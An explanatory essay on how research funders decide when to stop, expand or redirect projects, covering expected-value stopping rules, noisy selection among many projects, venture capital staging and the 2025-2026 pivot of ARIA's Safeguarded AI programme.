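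The funder should end a project when the remaining cost exceeds the chance of success multiplied by the value of success. After a missed 70/30 milestone, the chance of success is 4.5%. If success is worth $40 million, the project is worth $1.8 million, which is less than the remaining cost of $2 million. If success is worth $50 million, the project is worth $2.25 million and the funder should continue. Funders who hope for enormous successes therefore need especially strong evidence before they stop a project, unless most of its cost still lies ahead.

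Even a small change in what researchers propose could cancel the gain. If the threat of losing funding led teams to choose safer work, so that 9.5 projects in every 100 succeeded instead of 10, the funder would be slightly worse off than without the rule. Nobody has measured this effect at ARPA-E, and it may be smaller there because directors can change an unreasonable milestone.

DARPA's history suggests that stricter milestones might discourage academic researchers. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, made more use of "go/no-go" milestones, and DARPA ended projects that missed them. During this period, the share of DARPA's funding going to academic researchers fell by half, while its total funding stayed constant. Tether also moved the agency towards more applied work, so the milestones may not have caused the fall.

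Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think ARPA-style management requires goals that people can measure along the way. They doubt that it suits an attempt to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain, because nobody can practically measure that understanding. Progress on a theory of how ideal agents reason, such as MIRI tried to develop, is similarly hard to measure. A funder can set a deadline for a proof, but the proof may not show whether the theory is useful.

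### When trying many projects pays

A funder can also start many small projects and expand the one that looks best. How much this helps depends on how well early results distinguish the projects.

Let the true values of the projects follow a standard normal distribution, so that an average project has a value of 0 and about one in six has a value above 1. The funder sees each project's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of s. It then backs the project with the highest score. With ten projects:

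average score of the apparent winner = 1.54 × √(1 + s²)

average true value of the apparent winner = 1.54 / √(1 + s²)

The number 1.54 is the average of the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Errors increase the standard deviation of the scores to √(1 + s²), so the highest score is larger on average. But only 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in the scores comes from true value, so the average true value behind a high score is the score multiplied by that fraction.

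| Projects tried | True value of apparent winner, no noise | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

With very noisy signals (s = 3), trying 100 projects is worth slightly less than trying three and knowing exactly which is best. Doubling the number of projects from ten to 20 raises the winner's value by 0.33 when there is no noise but by only 0.10 when s is 3. If each extra project cost 0.02 on the same scale, the ten extra projects would cost 0.2. That would be worth paying for a funder with noiseless signals, but not for one with s = 3 unless the projects' direct value made up the difference.

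The noise may be worse than this in practice. The gain from choosing the top-scoring of ten is 1.54 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between score and value, which is 0.32 when s is 3. Among NIH's better-scored grants, review scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. The top-scoring of ten such grants would be about 0.15 standard deviations better than average.

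Funding 20 independent projects instead of ten still raises the standard deviation of their combined value from 3.2 to 4.5, whether or not the funder can tell which projects succeeded. If the funder would make the same next grants whatever the results, it cannot count this added variance as a benefit of exploration.

A normal distribution probably understates the importance of rare successes. If one project in 100 is a huge success, ten projects have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and 100 projects have a 63% chance. Trying many projects can be very valuable when success is unmistakable, or when other people will develop it without the funder's help. It is much less valuable when the funder must recognise the success from weak early signs and then spend heavily to develop it.

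Noise also makes the apparent winner look better than it is. At s = 1, the winner's average score is 2.18, but its average true value is 1.09. At s = 3, the figures are 4.87 and 0.49, so the score overstates the value tenfold. This happens even when everyone reports honestly, because the project with the highest score has usually had a lucky error. If the funder tested the winner again at s = 3, its score would average only 0.49. A funder who did not expect this drop might blame the team, or conclude that the research had stopped working when it was expanded, even though the project's true value had not changed.

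The funder can correct the winning score by dividing it by 1 + s², but it needs a reasonable estimate of s, which it can get by testing several projects twice. Retesting the leading few would also help the funder choose between them, provided the second test did not share the errors of the first.

### How cheaper experiments changed venture capital

Venture capital investors often fund a start-up in stages and decide after each one whether to continue. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), the economists Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied what happened when the first stage became cheaper. In 2006, Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet, which let many start-ups test a product without first buying expensive equipment. The study compared the industries that benefited most with other industries, before and after 2006.

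In the industries that benefited most, investors moved towards a strategy often called "spray and pray". They made small first investments in more start-ups, gave them less oversight and were more likely to abandon them afterwards. This made sense because the first tests were cheap and changed investors' beliefs considerably. In terms of the earlier formula, investors could try more projects, and s was low enough for the extra tries to be useful.

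The strategy also shifted support towards ideas whose prospects became clear quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less, made up a smaller share. A research funder that used the same strategy might run 50 short tests on current AI models and support no long theoretical projects. It would learn more per dollar, but might miss the work with the greatest direct value.

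Investors who abandon most of the start-ups they fund also risk the hot stove effect, although an abandoned start-up can sometimes find money elsewhere and prove them wrong.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried staged funding in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million AI safety programme that began in mid-2024 and will end in 2027. ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees of safety. Some teams would develop the theory and software for stating and checking the guarantees, others would develop the machine learning, and a third group would apply both to real problems.

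ARIA planned the machine learning work in two stages and published the call for the first, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), in April. The first stage would pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In the second, one non-profit organisation would receive £18 million and work until the end of 2027. According to ARIA, applicants would propose their own technical milestones and agree a final version with the programme's staff. The winner would send brief quarterly reports on progress and cost. Applicants know best what they can do, but they have a reason to choose milestones they would reach even if their approach were poor.

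ARIA cancelled the second stage shortly before applications closed, so no team got to attempt those milestones. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend over the last four or five leading models. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon exist anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. A colleague suggested stopping the stage immediately, and he quickly agreed.

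Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million went to a larger effort on theory and software. The original programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its safety. Ammann's second reason for changing the plan is that timely international agreement had become less likely.

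ARIA also changed its plans for applications. It dropped a second round of funding for uses in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, but existing application projects could finish on schedule. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

| Decision | Main stated reason | Did it follow the programme's research results? |
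|---|---|---|
| Cancel the £18 million machine-learning stage | AI companies would probably develop the abilities anyway | No |
| Spend the money on theory and software | AI was advancing faster than expected | No |
| Drop the second round for physical systems and favour cybersecurity | AI progress had made cyber threats more urgent | No |
| Consider extending a few application projects | Those teams had made "exceptional progress" | Yes |

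Outside events therefore prompted the main decisions. This is no criticism of ARIA, because a grant loses much of its value if someone else will soon produce the same result, even if the research would have gone well. Because ARIA had split the funding into stages, it could keep £18 million for something else, although the evidence for doing so came from outside the programme. MIRI likewise gave up Agent Foundations mainly because AI was advancing quickly.

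These decisions provide almost no evidence about whether the cancelled research would have worked, and a later funder shouldn't count that research as a failed experiment. Dalrymple's expectation that no team would win might also have reflected the quality of the proposals, though his explanation was that the work had become less valuable. People can check his forecast about AI companies, but he gave no date or probability for it when he explained the decision.

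Less public information is available about the theory projects. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of them as "closed" and at least 11 as "active", but did not show whether any had ended early. Some or all of the closed projects may have reached their planned end.

ARIA's newer plans should produce clearer feedback. As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate red team will attack each finished system. A successful attack would show ARIA within months that a proof had relied on a false assumption or left out something important. A failed attack would be weaker evidence, because another attacker might still succeed.

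Dalrymple's reasons for the new focus included the faster feedback in information technology and the need to have an effect sooner. Like the venture investors, ARIA has thus moved towards work whose results appear quickly. It still funds slower work on theory and software. Ammann expects the most important uses of that work to come from other people after the programme has ended and ARIA has spent the money.
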